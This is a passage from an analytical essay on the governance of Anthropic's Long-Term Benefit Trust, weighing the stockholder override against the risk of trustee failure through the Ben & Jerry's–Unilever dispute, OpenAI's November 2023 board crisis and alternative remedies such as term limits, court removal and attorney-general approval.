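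The square-root rule would also give more votes to anyone who divided their shares among many companies. An investor who split 30 million shares equally among 100 shell companies would get ten times as many votes. Dukakis saw this problem and suggested that shares lose their votes when the original owner transfers them. That would also stop an outsider from buying up votes to attack the Trust, but it would not stop an investor who used many companies from the start. Dukakis recognised that it might cause trouble if Anthropic went public, since every sale on a stock exchange would remove votes until hardly any were left.

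Anthropic gave employees a say in a different way, through Class E stock.

### Judgments of the Trust's independence in late 2026

Just before the filing, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz described the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. Later commentators had the documents, and several found the Trust's power substantial.

Gadinis (2026), a scholar of corporate law, argues in the opinion article *Berkeley Law professor* that the Trust's directors are largely shielded from market pressure, so they could put the public interest first and withstand a falling share price. He thinks governance can protect Anthropic's promise of safety but cannot fulfil it alone, and he sees the monitoring of failures as the company's greatest challenge. The directors' protection from market pressure, as he describes it, depends on who elects them, so an override that took away the Trust's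 seats would remove that protection.

Sharma, who advises on AI standards, also describes the right to elect a board majority as substantial power. He wants investors to ask how management, the board and the Trust would resolve a disagreement, and whether the arrangements would survive the financial pressure of a delayed release.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law was more cautious, telling Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the co-founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

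In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about the filing. They discussed the trustees, the classes of stock and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. The published summary does not mention the override or give Tallarita's view of the Trust's independence, so it does not support citing him for either side of this argument. He had been sceptical about such arrangements in general. Fried and Reiter quote a 2023 article in which he wrote, about OpenAI, that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

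### Revocable by investors, or by founders and employees

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the company's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Investors can still influence a company that needs their money, but since the listing it has been hard for them to revoke the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the co-founders and employees can revoke it together.

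Under such a rule, the model depends on how much loss the co-founders and the employees will tolerate, since both groups must agree to an override. The limits of outside investors no longer matter. If the co-founders' company would vote for an override once a decision reduced Anthropic's value by 20%, but enough employees would do so only at 30%, the trustees could impose a loss of up to 30%.

Money may not be the main concern for either group, though. If the co-founders share the trustees' fears about a model, they might support an expensive delay that most investors would oppose. They would probably be less supportive if the directors the trustees elected tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. Investors might accept a capable replacement, but Amodei and his sister are two of the seven people who decide how the Class F share votes.

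The trustees are therefore safer when they disagree with investors about profit than when they disagree with the co-founders about how to run the company. An independent trust should be able to survive a disagreement with the co-founders, since they include Anthropic's most senior managers. According to Sharma, the co-founders' company also has its own right to enforce the trust agreement, separate from the 10% rule for outside investors.

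Needing the employees' agreement could protect the trustees, especially if many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. But OpenAI's experience suggests they might side with their managers instead. Fried and Reiter recount how OpenAI's employees credibly threatened to leave for Microsoft in large numbers after the board fired Altman. The two also cite a Harvard Law Review note, which argues that employees paid in stock will care more about profit than a company's social mission. That could apply to the many Anthropic employees who probably own Class A shares.

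## The argument that the override protects against trustee failure

The argument for the override is that the trustees themselves might fail. They choose their own successors, hold no stock and do not stand for election. If most of them became careless or stubborn without breaking the law, nobody outside the Trust could replace them unless stockholders had some power to step in.

### The reasons Anthropic and its lawyers gave

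Anthropic justified the override mainly on the grounds that the Trust's design was new. Corporate governance scholars and practising lawyers had already "red teamed" the structure, or searched it for weaknesses, but Anthropic still wanted to see how the Trust worked before recommending it to others. By this reasoning, stockholders might need to repair the Trust even if every trustee were honest and able.

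Morley and colleagues were more concerned with how the trustees might behave, though they did not say which actions stockholders might need protection from. Neither they nor Anthropic presented the override as a protection for the public.

Both reasons support the override as a compromise between letting any majority of stockholders dismantle the Trust and requiring the trustees' consent for any change to it. The high threshold lets stockholders correct a mistake that nearly all of them recognise, but prevents a bare majority from ending the Trust after one unpopular decision.

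Investors may also refuse to accept a trust without an override. Fried and Reiter expect any company that later adopts a similar body to copy Anthropic's failsafe. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a trust with an override is usually no trust at all. That is a good argument for having some override, but it doesn't settle how high the threshold should be or whose votes should count.

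### Failures the override could answer

A rival company, a government or Anthropic's own managers might win over the trustees, who would then serve those interests instead of the Trust's purpose. Stockholders would have strong reason to remove trustees who favoured a rival, but much less reason to remove trustees who had grown too friendly with the managers, because such trustees would seldom get in the way of profit. One trustee has already left for a senior job at the company, and others who hoped to follow might hesitate to challenge its leaders.

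Incompetent trustees might choose poor directors, miss a serious risk or neglect their work. Stockholders could already complain that the trustees have been slow to fill board seats. Able trustees can decline to renew a weak colleague's one-year term, but if most trustees are weak, the override may be the only way to replace them.

The trustees could deadlock whenever their number is even. The four in office in autumn 2026 could split two against two over a new trustee and leave the fifth seat empty indefinitely. Stockholders could resolve this without removing anyone, by amending the trust agreement to give the chair a casting vote or to let someone else fill a seat after a fixed time.

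The design could also stop fitting the company. Since 2023 Anthropic's board has grown from five seats to seven, and the company has gone public. Trustees who saw that a rule no longer worked could agree with stockholders to change it, so stockholders need the override only when the trustees refuse. They can use it whether the trustees refuse to protect their own power or because they sincerely believe the change would do harm.

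### Why Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure

Fried and Reiter give the fullest defence of the override. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can put a company's social mission ahead of its investors' profits. Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because the company needs money and its founders and stock-owning employees want it to grow. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much.

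Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward ordinary directors when the share price rises, but cannot pay guardians for benefiting humanity because it has no comparable measure of that benefit. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians either, little deters guardians from making a reckless decision. In Fried and Reiter's worst case, "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission they were defending.

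They find only three companies that have combined guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

| | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Nine seats for independent directors | Directors of the nonprofit parent | Up to five trustees |
| What they control | Social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving | The whole business | The election of four of seven directors |
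| Investors' formal power to remove them | None | None | The override, by supermajority |
| Who won the first open conflict | The owner | Employees and investors | No open conflict so far |

Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic the safest of the three for investors. The Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, so the trustees never have to ignore them. The trustees also have less power than OpenAI's nonprofit, which can appoint the company's entire board and veto major transactions. But Fried and Reiter give the most weight to the override, because it lets stockholders end the arrangement if the trustees go too far.

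They acknowledge that an override that stops trustees from doing too much also weakens them when they are right, which makes the usual complaint about guardians more likely to come true. Fried was also cautious about the evidence. He told Gioino (2026), for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that another company might copy the structure if it worked at Anthropic for 10 or 15 years. He added that needing the trustees' support could slow decisions in a fast-moving business.

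Two crises at two companies without an override is a striking record, but the sample is very small and depends on which companies are counted. A charitable trust with self-appointed trustees controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Outside investors cannot dismiss the people in charge of either body. Fried and Reiter leave both companies out because the trust relies on Hershey's profits to support a school, and the foundation relies on Novo Nordisk's to fund medical research and other causes. That distinction is fair, but it also means that the danger comes from combining irremovable guardians with a mission that can be expensive for investors, not from irremovable guardians alone.

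Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not say which dispute it was or which side called him.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only stockholder. As part of the deal, it accepted an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors chose one another. Only a majority of those directors could have one of them removed. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

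For two decades Unilever and the independent board kept their disagreements private. The board says it succeeded in 2008, when Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the independent directors objected.

The public conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territory and would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors had not agreed to this promise, and they publicly disowned the announcement.

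More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. According to Fried and Reiter, at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold stock worth $111 million. Gioino puts the total at nearly $1 billion across seven states. Even that total was less than 1% of Unilever's market value at the time, about $150 billion.

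The other losses are harder to attribute to the dispute. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, while Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing financial results around the time of the announcement, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its profits. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for his retirement links it to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for a drug company's consumer business, and to the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect from these other problems.

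Unilever then defeated the directors without removing them. In June 2022 it gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank, which left him better off than he had been as a licensee. The directors sued the next month, settled in December, and sued again in November 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement.

The owner eventually got rid of them as well. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum gave Ben & Jerry's directors a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. According to CFO Brew (2026), Magnum also accused Mittal of serious misconduct, while co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the social mission it claimed to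 be strengthening. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. Brady (2026) reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December 2026.

Guardians whom an owner cannot easily dismiss can keep an expensive dispute going for years. In Unilever's case, four and a half years passed between the announcement and a board without them. With an override, Unilever could have ended the dispute within weeks.

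However, the same power would have destroyed the arrangement. A supermajority requirement protects guardians only when many stockholders hold the votes, and Unilever owned all the stock. Even a 99% threshold would have let it act alone, so it could have dismissed the directors in 2008 and closed the factory.

The case is also only weak evidence that the directors had so much power that it harmed their mission. They failed because Unilever could still transfer the business in Israel to someone else. If they had controlled the trademarks outright, they might have achieved what they wanted, at Unilever's expense.

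### OpenAI in November 2023

The directors of the OpenAI nonprofit had much more power than those at Ben & Jerry's. They controlled the subsidiary that ran the whole business, and its investors had no vote in choosing them. The company had told those investors that they might lose their whole investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the decision only minutes in advance. Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. An OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

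Two days later the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By 22 November the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the directors who had opposed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

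Fried and Reiter consider this another case of double trouble. The directors endangered the investors' money. Afterwards Altman was still in charge, and most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, had left or would soon leave. This reading assumes the directors acted at least partly for safety. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute the directors' reasons three years later, and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. If safety was a minor reason, the episode is more an example of a board mishandling a dismissal than of guardians defeating their own purpose.

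Investors had no formal power, but they got the decision reversed in less than a week because OpenAI depended on people who could leave. About 91% of the staff signed the letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat believable.

Employees' ability to resign weakens the claim that investors need an override for protection. If Anthropic's employees were loyal to their leaders, they could oppose the trustees by threatening to resign, whatever the trust agreement required, and a large investor or competitor could offer to hire them. The trustees may therefore be easier to defeat than any voting threshold suggests.

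Supporters of the override can reply that a vote is better than a mass resignation because it has known rules, includes stockholders who are not employees and leaves the company intact. But a formal vote would not stop employees from threatening to resign. Employees who wanted to reverse a decision would probably use whichever method was faster, and at OpenAI the letter threatening resignation was faster.

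Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, investors holding two-thirds of the votes outside its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, have been able to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. The Foundation can immediately choose their replacements, so Fried and Reiter doubt that the power matters much. Anthropic's override is stronger because it applies to the people who choose the directors.

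### Removing trustees who have done nothing wrong

As Anthropic and its lawyers described it, the override requires no finding of misconduct, so stockholders could use it both against trustees who had taken bribes and against trustees whose directors had delayed a profitable model for good reasons. The override needs this breadth to fix honest mistakes or a faulty design, but the same breadth means trustees can lose their power for doing their job.

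How good the bargain is depends on how well stockholders can tell good trustees from bad. Suppose 20 companies have trusts like Anthropic's, and at each the trustees force a decision that costs stockholders a lot of money. The trustees are right at 12 companies and wrong at eight. Stockholders override them at three of the 12 and at six of the eight.

Three of the nine overrides would then defeat trustees who were right. The override would still do more good than harm unless one wrongful override did more than twice the damage of one uncorrected mistake. In ordinary business the damage might be about equal. But Anthropic created the Trust mainly for extreme events, and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be far worse than delaying a harmless one. Trustees can also make grave mistakes, such as dismissing managers who take safety seriously, so the ratio will not always favour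 leaving them in place.

An override would benefit the public only when the public's interests matched those of the voting stockholders. Those interests could easily match if the trustees were corrupt or had stopped working, but they are unlikely to match if the trustees were too timid, because stockholders tend to lose money when trustees do too much and may gain when they do too little. The override therefore does nothing about trustees who let profit come first, which is the failure that critics of guardians usually expect.

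Fried and Reiter similarly warn regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. They think an override would considerably reduce guardians' ability to protect society. They add that guardians at one or two companies can achieve little if competitors rush to take up the projects those companies abandon.

The listing complicates the argument for stockholders too. In their May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter treated the override as a power belonging to investors. If Mowshowitz is right that the co-founders and employees now hold it, the override would protect investors only when the co-founders shared the investors' complaint.

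The override would also be a poor remedy for one kind of capture. If the trustees became so close to the co-founders that they stopped supervising them, the people with the power to replace the trustees would be the ones who benefited from the lack of supervision.

### Other ways to deal with failing trustees

Anthropic could have dealt with some of these failures more narrowly. Two of the main alternatives, short trustee terms and removal by a court, already exist in some form. The others would restrict the override.

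One-year terms let the trustees drop a weak colleague without a public accusation, but this protection works only while most trustees are sound, because a captured majority could use the same rule to push out the last independent trustee. Frequent departures also deprive the Trust of experience. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, the Trust's chair credited Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two founding trustees who had left, with helping to build it from the ground up.

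A limit on total years of service would stop trustees from reappointing one another indefinitely. Such a limit is safe only if nobody can change it opportunistically. Magnum used one to remove three directors at once by counting the years they had already served.

A court can already remove trustees for bribery or gross neglect, and it would protect trustees who had only made an unpopular decision. But it would normally have no reason to correct an honest misjudgment or redesign a trust that was out of date. Lawsuits are also slow. The second case between the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever was still going 18 months after it began, and the technology that Anthropic's trustees supervise can change a great deal in that time.

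Anthropic could require a state attorney general's approval for any override. Unlike the voters, an attorney general has a duty to the public.

OpenAI's restructuring shows that requiring such approval can change a company's plans. In December 2024 the company announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and after talks with them it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. The new structure they accepted that October kept the nonprofit in control. They also insisted that directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

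The process took ten months, which would be a long time to wait if trustees were doing serious harm. Attorneys general in both states are also elected, and companies can lobby them. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general will always have the will, resources or political strength to enforce a company's mission. In his interview with Gioino, Fried said that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to relax the terms.

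Anthropic would also have to create this role, because attorneys general supervise charities such as the OpenAI nonprofit, and Anthropic's Trust is not a charity. An official might refuse the role or lack the expertise for it.

If an override took effect only after 90 days, stockholders would have time to reconsider a decision made in anger. The trustees could explain their actions, and journalists and regulators could examine the dispute. OpenAI's board was largely replaced within a week of firing Sam Altman, before outsiders knew much about why it had fired him.

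Corrupt trustees would also have the 90 days, and could use them to replace directors or hide evidence. The trust agreement could suspend their powers during the wait, but then the vote would have an immediate effect, and stockholders might get what they wanted from the suspension alone. A better rule might suspend only the trustees' power to appoint or remove anyone. Even so, a delay would bind only the voters, and employees could still threaten to resign the next morning.

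Anthropic could allow an override only for listed reasons, such as fraud, prolonged absence or a deadlock lasting six months. Trustees who did their job even when it reduced profit would then be much safer from an override than they are now. But stockholders would lose the power to correct honest mistakes and faults that nobody had thought to list. Anthropic's main stated reason for having an override was to deal with such unforeseen faults.

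People would also argue about what the listed causes meant. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors had to keep to the company's "historical social mission", which its articles of incorporation described as progressive but nonpartisan. The directors believed that ending sales in the West Bank served that mission, but Fried and Reiter think it plainly did not. A list of causes would also give stockholders a reason to accuse trustees of misconduct when they really objected to a decision.

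Anthropic could use different rules for different failures. A modest majority might be enough to dismiss a trustee once a court or an independent arbitrator had found misconduct, while reducing the Trust's powers would require a very large majority and a waiting period. This would make it easier than it is now for stockholders to remove a corrupt trustee and harder for them to punish an honest one. But stockholders would have to approve the change, which would limit their own power over the trustees.
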